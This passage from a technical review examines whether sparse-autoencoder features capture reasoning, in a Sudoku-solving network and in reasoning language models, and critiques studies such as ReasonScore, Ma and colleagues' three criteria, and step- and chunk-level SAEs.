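The SAE might also have separate features for separate digits. Suppose 20% of cells have a row clash, the clashes are spread evenly across the nine digits, and nine features each perfectly detect the clashes for one digit. Each feature's correlation with "row clash" would be only about 0.30, yet a program could recover the rule exactly by joining the nine features with "or".

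### Removing features from the Sudoku network

To see whether HRM depends on particular features, Rodrigues and Kang set the 50 most active ones to zero and continued the computation with what remained of the reconstruction. Accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points. Removing 50 random features lowered it by 3.4 points, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Removing the most active features lowered accuracy significantly more than removing random ones only when the number removed was 16 (3.1 points against 2.1). Rodrigues and Kang infer that HRM spreads its computation over the whole state instead of relying on a small set of features.

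Another explanation is that much of the loss comes from reconstruction error. The paper compared each run with the unaltered network, not with a run on the SAE's full reconstruction, so the measured loss includes this error. Of the 2,048 features, 1,799 never fired or fired less than 0.1% of the time. A random set of 50 drawn from the whole dictionary would therefore contain about 44 features that are almost always zero, and removing them would change very little. Oddly, removing 32 features caused a loss of about 12 points, while removing 50 or 64 caused a loss of about 4.

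Rodrigues and Kang also tested whether HRM's unusual training explained the lack of specialised features. Training normally adjusts HRM using only the last update in each round, so they trained a version using all the updates. Its SAE had no specialised features either. Removing the top 50 features lowered accuracy by 29.64 points, and removing 50 random ones lowered it by 29.63. Because two such different sets had nearly the same large effect, reconstruction error is an even more likely cause of the drop.

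### Does HRM represent the rules separately?

Linear probes can be used to look for the rules without the SAE. In the last round, probes on the high-level state detected row, column and box clashes with about 88% accuracy. The SAE might therefore have missed these clashes, but Rodrigues and Kang's table of results doesn't show the accuracy of always giving the more common answer. Their probe for correct digits was right 82.5% of the time, but HRM fills in about 82% of cells correctly, so always answering "correct" would do almost as well. The accuracy of the clash probes rose from 74% in the first round, but part of that rise could come from clashes becoming rarer as the answers improved.

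The three clash probes also had nearly the same direction, with an average cosine of about 0.95. Two probes for the same kind of clash, trained with different random seeds, had a lower cosine of about 0.71. This suggests that the probes detect a general conflict signal rather than three separate rules. Probes trained on cells that clash only in the row, or only in the column, would better test whether HRM distinguishes the rules.

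Removing the probes' directions from HRM's state had about as little effect as removing random directions. Redundancy could explain this too. Rodrigues and Kang report no probes for naked or hidden singles, so we don't know whether the SAE missed those or HRM never represents them.

HRM may well solve puzzles differently from a human player. It revises a whole grid of provisional digits, which Rodrigues and Kang describe as refinement guided by the constraints. They also cite Ren and Liu (2026), who argue that HRM is closer to a structured guesser. Such a network could respond to conflicts in its current guess without ever marking a cell as having only one possible digit.

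A second study of HRM, *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning* (Miyanishi and Morimura, 2026), found signs of Sudoku's rules outside individual features. It measured how strongly a very small change to one cell's activation would affect each other cell's activation. In the low-level state, about 25% of this influence was between cells in the same column but different boxes, although such pairs make up only 7.5% of all pairs. This suggests that the influence partly follows the column rule.

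Miyanishi and Morimura also trained SAEs with 2,048 features and removed the 30 most influential features one at a time. The removals didn't affect cells in the same row, column or box more than other cells, although one feature they show acted mainly on a pair of boxes. They conclude that the network's sensitivity to the constraints belongs to the representation as a whole and not to individual features. But larger random changes to a cell's activation didn't affect related cells more than others either. The column pattern may therefore hold only for very small changes, which makes it weak evidence that HRM uses the column rule when it solves a puzzle.

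## Features selected from written reasoning

Sudoku has known rules, but nobody has a list of the rules a language model follows when it answers an ordinary question, so some researchers start from what the model writes. A reasoning model, such as DeepSeek-R1, writes a long passage called a reasoning trace before it answers, and researchers look for SAE features that are more active on traces than on other text. This method, called contrastive selection, works with any model and requires no known rules. But traces also contain more surface cues, such as "wait" and "therefore", and the method would also select a feature that responds only to those cues.

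### ReasonScore

In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) claim to have found features causally linked to reasoning. They studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by training Llama-3.1-8B further. Their SAE has 65,536 features at layer 19.

They first compared R1's traces with standard solutions to the same problems and listed the words that were much more frequent in the traces. After removing words that are common in books, they picked ten that suggest doubt, reflection or a change of approach. They hypothesized that such words, including "maybe" and "wait", mark the moments when the model is reasoning internally.

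ReasonScore measures how strongly a feature's activity concentrates around these words, from two tokens before each one to three tokens after it. In simplified notation:

score = N × H^0.7 − F

N is the feature's share of all feature activity near the ten words, and F is its share everywhere else. H is 1 if the feature is equally active near all ten words and 0 if it is active near only one of them.

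Suppose N is 0.3% and F is 0.1%. A feature equally active near all ten words scores 0.2%. If it is active near only two of them, H is 0.30 and the score drops to about 0.03%. If it is active only near "wait", the score is −0.1%. ReasonScore therefore screens out features that detect a single word, but a feature that detects hesitant writing in general could still score highly.

Galichin and colleagues read examples of text that activated the 200 highest-scoring features. They kept 46 that seemed to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection. None of these is a proposition or a step of inference. A program could use an uncertainty feature to detect uncertainty in the model, but not to identify what the uncertainty is about.

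### Steering with the selected features

Galichin and colleagues then steered the model with each of the 46 features, adding the feature's direction at twice the feature's highest observed value. On MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, nine features raised accuracy by at least half a point, 29 had little effect or lowered it by up to two points, and eight lowered it by up to four. They also tested the nine that raised accuracy, and one that shortened the traces, on AIME 2024, which has 30 competition problems, and GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions.

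The table gives the percentage of correct answers, by majority vote over four attempts, and the average trace length in thousands of tokens.

| Steered feature | AIME | Length | MATH-500 | Length | GPQA | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 | 12.4 | 93.2 | 3.9 | 50.0 | 7.9 |
| 4395 | 56.7 | 14.7 | 95.4 | 4.1 | 52.0 | 8.5 |
| 16778 | 56.7 | 14.1 | 94.0 | 4.7 | 51.0 | 9.0 |
| 61104 | 66.7 | 12.0 | 95.0 | 3.6 | 53.0 | 7.5 |
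| 3942 | 56.7 | 11.1 | 93.0 | 3.4 | 46.5 | 6.7 |

The abstract reports a 2.2% gain in performance and a 20.5% increase in trace length, both on MATH-500 but from different features. Feature 4395 gave the larger accuracy gain, 11 problems, while feature 16778 gave the longest traces but a gain of only four problems. Feature 61104 had the largest gain on AIME, also four problems, and it shortened the traces on all three benchmarks, so longer traces can't explain that gain.

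Galichin and colleagues chose nine of the features for their results on MATH-500, so luck may account for part of the improvement there. The other two benchmarks are a fairer test, and six of the seven features in their table improved scores on both. However, one AIME problem changes the score by 3.3 points, and they compared the steered runs with unsteered ones instead of with runs steered in random directions.

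In one example from the paper, the model is asked to convert the point (0, 3) to polar coordinates. It normally writes about 1,500 tokens. When steered, it writes about 2,000, checks its result by other methods, and writes that it has "covered all the bases". The answer is correct both times.

### Are the features new in reasoning models?

To find out where the features come from, Galichin and colleagues trained more SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B and on the reasoning model, using either ordinary text or reasoning traces. They counted a feature as present in an SAE if one of the SAE's directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the feature's direction.

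| Model | Text for training the SAE | Present, of the 46 | Present, of the 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary | 0% | 6% |
| Reasoning model | Ordinary | 0% | 9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Traces | 4% | 17% |
| Reasoning model | Traces | 51% or 60% | 73% or 78% |

(The last row has two figures because they reached that combination in two ways, changing either the model or the text first.)

Galichin and colleagues conclude that the features exist only in models with reasoning training, but the SAE in the second row also comes from the reasoning model and contained none of the 46. An SAE can therefore lack a feature even when the model has whatever the feature represents. The last two rows are the better comparison because both SAEs were trained on traces, and the large difference between them suggests that reasoning training changed something. Galichin and colleagues acknowledge that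 the training may have rotated an existing direction, which their cosine test would miss.

In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied backtracking, in which a model abandons one line of thought and tries another. They found a direction related to backtracking in the base model of the same pair. To compute it, they used GPT-4o to mark where the traces backtracked, averaged the activations from roughly 8 to 13 tokens before those points, and subtracted the average over the full traces.

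Adding this vector to the reasoning model made it backtrack more, even when the vector was computed from the base model's activations on the same traces. The vectors from the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, just above the threshold that Galichin and colleagues used. Neither vector made the base model backtrack. Ward and colleagues conclude that reasoning training gave a new use to a representation the base model already had.

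Their vector, which isn't an SAE feature, shows that a direction can influence backtracking without simply promoting the words that usually signal it. According to the logit lens, the vector doesn't directly make "wait" or "but" more likely. However, they measured backtracking mainly by how often the model wrote "wait" or "hmm", and random noise also made it write "wait" more often, though less than the vector did.

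The direction is a poor detector of backtracking because it is active throughout the traces, even where the model doesn't backtrack. Menon and colleagues had the opposite problem with their features in the formal languages, which tracked a rule but had no visible effect on the output.

### Three criteria for a reasoning feature

At ICML 2026, Ma and colleagues presented a test of whether contrastive selection finds reasoning or only its surface cues. They require a genuine reasoning feature to meet three criteria:

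1. It is reliably active on text that contains reasoning and much less active on other text.
2. It does not become active just because a text contains phrases that are common in traces, such as "therefore" or "let us consider".
3. It stays stable when someone rewords the reasoning without changing its logic.

For the first criterion, they compared reasoning texts with ordinary web text from a collection called the Pile. The reasoning texts came from either s1K-1.1, a set of traces for 1,000 hard maths problems, or General Inquiry, a set of about 6,000 questions on many subjects with written-out reasoning. They used 1,000 texts from each source, each at most 64 tokens long, and recorded every feature's highest value in each text. They then ranked the features by Cohen's d:

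d = (average on reasoning texts − average on web texts) / s

Here s is the pooled standard deviation, which measures how much the values vary within the two groups. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The top 100 features became the candidates, and their average d was between 0.68 and 1.04 in the main experiments.

These candidates were not very good detectors. When Ma and colleagues ranked features by AUC instead in one setting, the top 100 averaged only 0.67, where 0.5 is chance.

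The candidates also depended heavily on the source of the reasoning texts. For the same Gemma model and layer, the lists from s1K-1.1 and General Inquiry shared only 11 to 32 of their 100 features. A feature for reasoning in general should appear on both lists, so most candidates probably reflect something more specific, such as mathematical vocabulary or writing style.

### Inserting words into ordinary text

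For the second criterion, Ma and colleagues found the words and short phrases in the reasoning texts that most strongly activated each candidate feature, and inserted a few of them into web texts. They tried eight insertion methods, such as putting three tokens at the start or scattering them through the text, and used the strongest effect for each feature.

They ran the test in 22 configurations, each combining a model, a layer, a set of reasoning texts and a way of ranking features. In the 14 main configurations, 45% to 90% of the candidates responded to the inserted words with a d of at least 0.2. The paper gives this range for all 22, but its appendices contain values from 43% to 96%.

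Many of these effects were small. If we count only medium and large ones, the range in the main configurations is 29% to 75%. Even the small effects are unlikely to be due to chance. With 500 texts in each group, a feature with no real response would reach a d of 0.2 less than 1% of the time, even with eight attempts.

A more serious problem is that Ma and colleagues compared the altered texts with unaltered ones. Inserting three words makes a text less natural, and some features may respond to that rather than to the particular words. A comparison with the same texts containing three unrelated words would have separated the two effects.

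It is also unclear how closely inserted words reproduce a feature's response to a real reasoning trace. For layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B with s1K-1.1, the candidate features' mean activation was 417 on web text, 550 after insertion and 558 on reasoning text. Ma and colleagues describe the last two as at parity, but the medians were 26, 69 and 144, so insertion raised the median only about a third of the way to its level on reasoning text.

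### Counterexamples from a language model

The features that didn't respond to inserted words could still respond to a longer pattern, such as a style of explanation. Ma and colleagues took up to 20 of these features from each main configuration, 248 in total, and had Gemini 3 Pro search for counterexamples.

Gemini received texts that strongly activated the feature and proposed a pattern that might explain them. It then wrote five texts that fit the pattern but contained no reasoning, and five paraphrases of real reasoning that avoided the pattern. A text without reasoning counted as a false positive if it activated the feature above half of its highest value on the original texts, and a paraphrase counted as a false negative if it stayed below 5% of that value. The search ended when Gemini had three of each or after ten rounds. Gemini then classified the feature as genuine or not.

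It classified none of the 248 features as genuine and, with high confidence, classified 236 of them as tracking something else. None of the features tested in the additional configurations passed either.

Feature 4010 at layer 22 of Gemma-3-4B fires on the word "I" in the phrase "First, I need to". Its value was about the same whether the phrase introduced a maths problem or wiping a table. The feature stayed off for a paraphrase about Olivia, who has seven marbles and finds two more, which still contained the sum 7 + 2 = 9 but left out the phrase.

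Some of the other counterexamples are less convincing. One that is supposed to contain no reasoning describes a person working out whether a car's tyres have enough air by looking up the recommended pressure, which is simple practical reasoning. In another, the original text is a plan for answering a question about AI research, while the paraphrase says only that generative AI is advancing rapidly. Because the paraphrase leaves out the plan, a feature for planning should have switched off. Ma and colleagues don't report having people check the counterexamples for such problems.

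In two configurations, Ma and colleagues used the SAE that Galichin and colleagues had trained, but they chose its features by Cohen's d, not by ReasonScore. They therefore didn't directly test the 46 features from the earlier study. Those 46 seem at least as likely to follow surface cues as the features they did test, because ReasonScore selects features by their activity near particular words. Testing the 46 with the same procedure would be easy.

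### Why sparsity favours a stable cue

Ma and colleagues also prove a theorem that suggests why an SAE might learn a feature for "wait" more easily than one for reasoning. Their simplified activation has two parts:

h = a v + b g

The direction v is a cue that is the same in every trace, and a is its strength. The random vector g represents everything that varies between traces, such as the wording and how the solution is divided into steps. It has n independent components and an average squared length of 1, and b sets its overall strength.

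The SAE in this model has a perfect dictionary, with one feature for the cue and one for each of the n components, all at right angles to one another. It chooses the feature values z that minimise:

‖h − Wz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

W contains the dictionary's directions, which are at right angles to each other, so each feature can be treated separately. The penalty moves every value towards zero by λ/2, and any component smaller than λ/2 becomes zero.

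The cue has all its strength in one component, so it loses only a little. The varied part divides its strength among n components with a typical size of b/√n. As n grows, more of them fall below λ/2. The theorem limits the share of the varied part's energy (its average squared length) that remains in the feature values:

share kept ≤ 2φ(u)/u, where u = λ√n / (2b)

Here φ(u) is the height of the standard normal curve at u. Suppose the penalty ratio λ/b is 0.2, with b = 1, so components smaller than 0.1 disappear. The last column comes from an exact formula in the proof.

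| Dimensions of the varied part | Typical size of a component | Average number of active features | Limit on the share kept | Exact share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 32 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 18 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 900 | 0.03 | 2 | 0.003 | 0.0004 |

A cue with a strength of 1 would keep a value of 0.9, or 81% of its energy, in all three rows.

A second theorem limits how much of the varied part's energy a Top-K SAE can retain. If the SAE keeps 20 features and the varied part has 900 dimensions, the limit is about 38% on average. With 100 dimensions, the formula gives a limit above 100%, so the theorem places no restriction on the SAE.

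### What the theorem assumes

The setup favours the SAE by giving it a perfect dictionary, which real SAEs don't have. Other simplifications are more serious. The setup assumes that feature directions don't overlap, but real ones do, and the theorem describes the best feature values for a fixed dictionary, not how an SAE learns its dictionary. Ma and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for their experiments, not as a full account of SAE training.

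The theorem's most important assumption is that the varied part has no structure, meaning that its strength is spread over all n components every time. Real reasoning might instead use a few components from a long list. Suppose 900 components are possible but only four are present at once, each with a size of 0.5. All four are well above the threshold of 0.1, and the SAE keeps 64% of their energy. The varied part disappears in the theorem because many components are present together, not because many are possible.

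The mathematics also doesn't specify which part is the reasoning. Suppose a model used the same direction whenever it applied a general rule to a particular case, while the wording and subject changed. That direction would be v, and the theorem would predict that the SAE keeps the reasoning and loses the wording. So the theorem explains why SAEs favor stable directions, but evidence that reasoning lacks one has to come from experiments.

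### Could a good feature pass?

Ma and colleagues tested no positive control, meaning a feature already known to be good and therefore expected to pass. Without one, it is hard to know whether all the candidates failed because they didn't represent reasoning or because almost any SAE feature would fail.

Ordinary features also miss texts they should detect. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* tested features on new texts that a language model wrote to resemble known examples. Some features with a clear meaning responded to only a moderate or small share of these texts. Three false negatives are therefore not unusual for an SAE feature, even one with a much simpler meaning than reasoning.

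One could run the same search on a feature for a language or for negation, using texts designed to trigger it wrongly and paraphrases designed to hide its subject. If those features also failed, the result would be stronger evidence about SAEs or the test than about reasoning.

The number of counterexamples required is also small compared with the number of attempts, since Gemini could write up to 50 texts of each kind. Suppose a feature has a 10% chance of responding wrongly to each text written to fool it, independently of the others. It would have an 89% chance of producing at least three false positives in 50 texts, and a 79% chance of producing at least three errors of each kind. Such a feature would usually fail, although many people would call it a fairly good detector.

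However, the actual features failed much faster. Ma and colleagues report the number of rounds for 153 features, and 75% of these searches ended within two rounds, or ten texts of each kind. The imagined feature would produce three errors of each kind that quickly only about 0.5% of the time. So the strict rule can't explain most of the failures, unless many of the counterexamples were invalid.

### Reasoning traces and web text

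The choice of texts to compare may matter more than the number of counterexamples. Reasoning traces and web text differ in subject, style and format, so contrastive selection can find many features unrelated to reasoning. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that some of the web text may also contain reasoning, which would make a real reasoning feature look less distinctive.

Their selection rules probably also excluded features for particular kinds of inference. A candidate needed an AUC of at least 0.6. A feature that never fires on web text and fires on a share p of the reasoning texts has an AUC of 0.5 + p/2, so it must fire on at least 20% of the reasoning texts to qualify. Suppose a feature perfectly detected steps from a class to one of its members, as in the argument about Mira, but only 5% of the short texts contained such a step. Its AUC would be 0.525, too low to become a candidate.

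The 64-token limit may have made this worse. An appendix describes the texts as truncated, which would mean that many were the openings of traces. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), a study of traces from DeepSeek-R1 and related models, labels the usual opening "initialization", in which the model rephrases the task and gives its first thoughts. It treats deduction, in which the model draws conclusions from its current approach and assumptions, as a separate behaviour. If Ma and colleagues mostly used openings, that would help explain why so many of their features responded to phrases like "First, I need to".

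Comparing deduction with other behaviours inside the same traces would remove many differences in subject and style. In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein instead gave two Pythia models the same maths problems with and without a prompt to reason step by step. Moving a small set of features from the step-by-step run into the plain run increased the score for the answer in the larger model, Pythia-2.8B, but had no reliable effect in Pythia-70M. This comparison keeps the problem the same, but the two prompts still differ in wording.

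None of these comparisons separates good reasoning from bad. The invalid argument that Mira must be a violinist because she is a musician would count as reasoning text in all of them. A feature that fires on both this argument and its valid version could represent the act of drawing a conclusion, or just the word "so". To find a feature for valid inference, researchers would have to compare valid and invalid arguments made from the same words. They could then paraphrase both versions and check whether the feature still separates them. Neither Galichin and colleagues nor Ma and colleagues did this, so their results leave open whether any SAE feature tracks logical validity.

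### Steering that lowers scores

Ma and colleagues also steered Gemma-3-12B with its three top features for s1K-1.1, using the same formula and strength as Galichin and colleagues.

| Steered feature | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

The paper's abstract describes these as "minimal changes", which is accurate only for feature 578. The other two cut GPQA accuracy by about half or more, to below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The model was probably failing to give usable answers, as it may have done under ActivationReasoning when the steering strength was wrong.

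Such large drops are poor evidence about what the features represent. Adding twice a feature's highest value could disrupt the model whether the feature represents reasoning, a common phrase or nothing recognisable. Ma and colleagues tested only this strength and didn't steer with random directions for comparison. They treat steering as a supplementary check, since simple changes to the words a model writes can also raise benchmark scores.

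### Limits of the negative result

Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features that contrastive methods select. A feature could respond partly to a cue and partly to reasoning, and their test would reject it because of the cue. The model could also spread a step of reasoning over many features, or represent it in a non-linear way that no single feature captures. They also did not test features trained over longer spans of text. They recommend treating a difference in activation between reasoning and other text as a hypothesis, and testing it with inserted words, paraphrases and interventions before calling the feature a reasoning feature.

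## Features for whole reasoning steps and passages

None of the 248 SAE features that Ma and colleagues tested passed as genuine. Those SAEs all process one token at a time, but an inference spans more than one. For example, the argument that Mira is a musician because she is a violinist takes about 20 tokens, and no single token expresses the deduction.

The mismatch is only partial, because attention lets each token draw on earlier ones. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) cites earlier evidence that the activation at a full stop summarises the sentence before it. A token-level SAE could therefore have a feature for a whole inference. But its training also rewards it for reconstructing details such as the token's position and the likely next word, which compete with the inference for a limited number of active features.

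### What averaging keeps

The simplest way to get SAE features that cover a longer span of text is to average the activations over the span and train the SAE on the averages. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) averaged over each of 430,122 sentences from reasoning traces. Der and colleagues averaged over whole turns of a conversation between a person and a model.

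Suppose a passage has 100 tokens. A direction for the word "wait" has a strength of 20 at one token and 0 elsewhere, while a direction for the passage's theme has a strength of 1 at every token. The "wait" direction is 20 times as strong as the theme direction at that one token, but averaging over the passage reduces it to 0.2 and leaves the theme direction at 1. Averaging therefore weakens brief cues and keeps persistent ones, an effect Der and colleagues compare to a low-pass filter.

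The turn-averaged SAE loses a lot of detail about single tokens. Its squared error on them was 1.8 times the squared magnitude of the activations, so reconstructing every activation as zero would have been more accurate. On averaged activations, its error was 0.097, compared with 0.355 for an ordinary SAE.

In one example from Der and colleagues, a model gives 95 as the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The turn-averaged SAE activated a feature described as "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles", while the ordinary SAE's top features covered only digits and numerical reasoning. Der and colleagues picked this example by hand because the contrast was clear. If the model usually gets such puzzles wrong, the feature might respond to any answer, including correct ones. Checking whether it stays off when the model gives the correct answer, 88, would help test this.

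### Encoding a step given its context

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, split written solutions into steps at punctuation marks or line breaks and produce one list of feature values for each step. The list is meant to represent only what the step adds to the text before it.

Suppose a problem says that Mira buys 3 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 5. The first step is "3 × 12 = 36" and the second is "36 − 5 = 31". The numbers 36 and 5 are already in the context when the second step begins, so the code for that step needs to record little more than that it subtracts the pencils given away.

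The encoder is a small language model that reads the context C, a separator and the step s. Its last activation h becomes the sparse code z = ReLU(Wh + b). The decoder is another small language model, which receives the context and z and has to write the step again. The loss is:

L = −(1/n) Σ log P(tᵢ | C, z, t₁…tᵢ₋₁) + λ‖z‖₁

Here t₁ to tₙ are the tokens of the step. The first term is small when the decoder gives these tokens a high probability. This SAE has to reproduce text, whereas an ordinary SAE reconstructs an activation. The decoder can already see the context, so repeating it in z would increase the penalty without improving the prediction.

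To check that the code leaves out the context, Yang and colleagues decoded steps with a different problem as the context. Language models rated how independent the results were of the original context, with averages between 4.91 and 4.99 out of 5. However, the models were instructed to give nonsense a high score as long as it didn't repeat the original context. The ratings therefore support the claim that the code leaves out the context, but they don't show that it keeps the content of the step.

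Both language models in this SAE started as copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B or Llama-3.2-1B and were then trained to compress and rewrite steps. The SAE's features describe how the adapted encoder represents a finished step. Yang and colleagues infer that language models have some information about whether a step is correct before they generate it, but their encoder receives the whole step, including its result.

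### Predicting whether a step is correct

Yang and colleagues then trained probes to predict properties of each step from its code. To label steps as correct or incorrect, they used a program that checked the numbers for GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, and GPT-4o-mini for the harder MATH-500. They also used GPT-4o-mini to label "logicality", meaning how well a step connects with the ones before it, whether or not it is correct.

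The comparison includes two versions of a token-level SAE. One uses the features at the step's last token, and the other adds a trained transformer that combines the features of all the step's tokens. "Dense" refers to the activation h before it becomes the sparse code. The first three numeric columns give accuracy in percent, and the last gives the average error in predicting the step's length, in tokens.

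| Input to the probe | Correct, GSM8K | Correct, MATH-500 | Logicality, MATH-500 | Length error, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (majority or average guess) | 70.5 | 70.7 | 55.1 | 28.0 |
| Token-level SAE, last token | 72.4 | 86.8 | 60.6 | 29.1 |
| Token-level SAE, all tokens | 74.4 | 86.9 | 67.4 | 25.8 |
| Step-level SAE, Qwen, sparse | 78.6 | 82.7 | 76.6 | 2.1 |
| Step-level SAE, Qwen, dense | 72.3 | 74.5 | 70.4 | 22.7 |
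| Step-level SAE, Llama, sparse | 80.6 | 86.2 | 71.9 | 2.0 |
| Step-level SAE, Llama, dense | 73.4 | 79.1 | 63.4 | 20.6 |

The result for step length is the most striking but the least informative, because the code must contain whatever the decoder needs to reproduce the step, including where it ends. The same applies to the step's first token, which the probes also predicted well.

The gains on correctness are smaller, 8 to 10 points over majority guessing on GSM8K. On MATH-500, the token-level SAE that used all tokens did slightly better than either step-level SAE. Yang and colleagues write that token-level features can't predict most of these properties, which is hard to reconcile with an accuracy of 86.9%. The logicality results support their design better, since both step-level SAEs beat both token-level versions.

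These predictions had a modest practical use. Yang and colleagues had each model answer a question 16 times, then weighted each answer's vote by the predicted probability that it was correct. For the two small models, this raised accuracy by 0.6 to 3.3 points over an ordinary majority vote on three sets of easy maths problems. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the weighting led to one more correct answer out of 30 on AIME 2024 and no improvement on AIME 2025 or MATH-500.

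### The labels and the probe

None of these labels measures validity. A program that checks numbers will accept a correct number reached through bad reasoning, and it cannot check an argument without numbers. Yang and colleagues took the labels from the decoder's text, so some steps marked wrong may be correct steps that the decoder garbled.

GPT-4o-mini's labels cover more kinds of error, but they are only a model's output, and Yang and colleagues report no check of them against human judgements. Even perfectly accurate labels would not measure logical validity, since an invalid step can connect closely with its premises, and a valid one can reach a false conclusion, as in the argument that Mira is a plumber.

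The probe could also be computing some of the information it appears to read from the features. It is a three-layer neural network, although Yang and colleagues sometimes call it linear, so it can compute things that no feature represents. Suppose each step either adds or subtracts, one feature is on when the step adds, and another is on when the problem calls for adding. The step uses the right operation when both features are on or both are off. No weighted sum of the two values can separate right steps from wrong ones, but a small network can easily learn the rule. The probe would then predict correctness perfectly even if the language model had never compared the operation used with the one needed.

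The gap between the sparse and dense rows has a similar explanation. The sparse code is computed from h, so it can't contain information that h lacks. A three-layer probe with a wide enough first layer could learn the same W and b. The sparse code must therefore have made the properties easier for this probe to learn. That is useful, but a comparison with a truly linear probe would have been more informative about the features.

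It is also unclear how well single features can be interpreted. On average, 29% of the Qwen version's features and 16% of the Llama version's were active on a GSM8K step, far more than in most SAEs. Yang and colleagues used patterns in the text to predict when a feature fires, with an F1 between 0.73 and 0.79 in their main setting. They count this as a success, and it suggests that the features have consistent triggers. But a feature that can be predicted well from text patterns could be following wording rather than reasoning.

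### Pooling passages

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, a paper from September, tested directly for dependence on wording. They call their unit a chunk, a stretch of 32 to 512 tokens. The language model, Qwen3.5-9B-Base, reads each chunk separately, and the SAE receives the average activation:

μ = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n

The three trained versions each have 65,536 features, with an average of 128 active per chunk. Mean-Chunk reconstructs μ. Cross-Chunk uses μ to predict the average activation of the neighbouring chunk in the same document. Joint-Chunk does both.

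Training to predict a neighbouring passage favours features for what the two passages share, usually their subject. Cross-Chunk was best at matching passages from the same document that shared few words, placing the right one in the top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the best token-level SAE. A particular inference often occurs only once in a document, so representing it helps Cross-Chunk less in predicting the neighbour. Consistent with this, giving the neighbour more weight in Joint-Chunk made it worse at detecting reasoning in the original test passages.

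Wang and colleagues compared these SAEs with two token-level ones, BatchTopK and Temporal, trained on the same billion tokens. BatchTopK is a Top-K SAE that sets one limit on the number of active features across many tokens, so some tokens can have more than others. Temporal is also trained to keep some of its features similar from one token to the next.

### Five relations and their features

The test covers five relations that a passage can express:

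- causal mechanism, which explains how a cause produces an outcome
- planning, which organises actions towards a goal
- backtracking, which revises an earlier choice after an obstacle or new information
- conditional assumption, which develops what would follow if something were true
- induction, which extends a pattern from examples

DeepSeek V4 Pro, a language model, wrote 500 passages of about 280 to 420 words for each relation. Wang and colleagues used 400 of them to choose one feature per relation in each SAE and kept 100 for testing. They scored each candidate feature by:

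score = share of target passages that activate it − max(share of web texts, largest share for another relation)

A feature that fires on 70% of backtracking passages, 20% of planning passages and 5% of web texts would score 50 points. Unlike a comparison with web text alone, this rule screens out features for reasoning in general or for the style of the generated passages, because these would also fire on passages for the other four relations.

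Wang and colleagues then gave each feature a cutoff that at most 5% of 208 web documents exceeded. They fixed the features and cutoffs before scoring the test passages or writing the controls, so they couldn't adjust either to the results.

### One passage through both controls

Every test passage has two rewritten versions. The cue-free version keeps the relation and the general topic but removes the typical cue words and introduces new people and objects. The cue-only version keeps the original people, objects and setting, along with words that activate the token-level features, but replaces the events to remove the relation. The passages in this table are invented and much shorter than the real ones.

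| Version | Text | Backtracking? | Feature for "wait" | Feature for backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The movers got the piano to the second landing. Wait, it wouldn't clear the corner, so they went back and tried the lift. | Yes | On | On |
| Cue-free | Two brothers carried a wardrobe to the attic stairs, where the turn was too tight. Soon they were hoisting it through a window. | Yes | Off | On |
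| Cue-only | The movers asked the tenant to wait in the lobby while they brought the piano up in the lift. | No | On | Off |

A feature for moving furniture would fire on all three and fail on the last. Neither control is enough alone, because a feature that is always on passes the first and one that is always off passes the second. Wang and colleagues therefore average the two success rates, so any detector that ignores the text scores 50%, since whatever it gains on one control it loses on the other.

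### The results

On passages that backtrack without a cue, the Mean-Chunk feature fired 66% of the time, while the features of both token-level SAEs fired less than 5%. Wang and colleagues also report that the Mean-Chunk feature rejects passages that contain a cue but don't backtrack.

| Measure | BatchTopK | Temporal | Chunk-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue-free backtracking passages detected | Under 5% | Under 5% | 66% (Mean-Chunk) |
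| Average success on the two controls, all five relations | 46.6% | 25.9% | 59.2% to 64.0% (Joint-Chunk, three settings) |
| Features with a consistent meaning beyond surface form | 17.2% | 16.8% | 34.8% (Mean-Chunk) |

The second row is less encouraging, because across all five relations the three Joint-Chunk settings were only 9 to 14 points above a detector that ignores the text. Wang and colleagues single out backtracking, so the advantage is probably smaller on at least some of the other relations.

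Temporal had the best recall on the original passages, averaged over the relations, but it scored 25.9% on the controls, far below 50%. That score is the average of two success rates, which add up to 51.8%. Even if Temporal detected none of the cue-free passages, it must have fired on at least 48% of the cue-only ones. A program that relied on its features would often detect reasoning where there was none.

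The scoring may have put the token-level SAEs at a disadvantage. A passage's score is the highest value at any token or chunk, and a passage has many more tokens than chunks, so token-level features have more chances to fire by accident, which raises their cutoffs. Wang and colleagues therefore also averaged the token-level features over 128-token chunks and set new cutoffs. BatchTopK's detection rate for the original backtracking passages then fell by 31 points, and its rejection rate for the cue-only passages rose by 24 points. Averaging mostly made its feature fire less, on both real backtracking and cues. Temporal's results changed by no more than five points. But these runs kept the features chosen for the original scoring, and others might have worked better with averages.

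### How fair are the controls?

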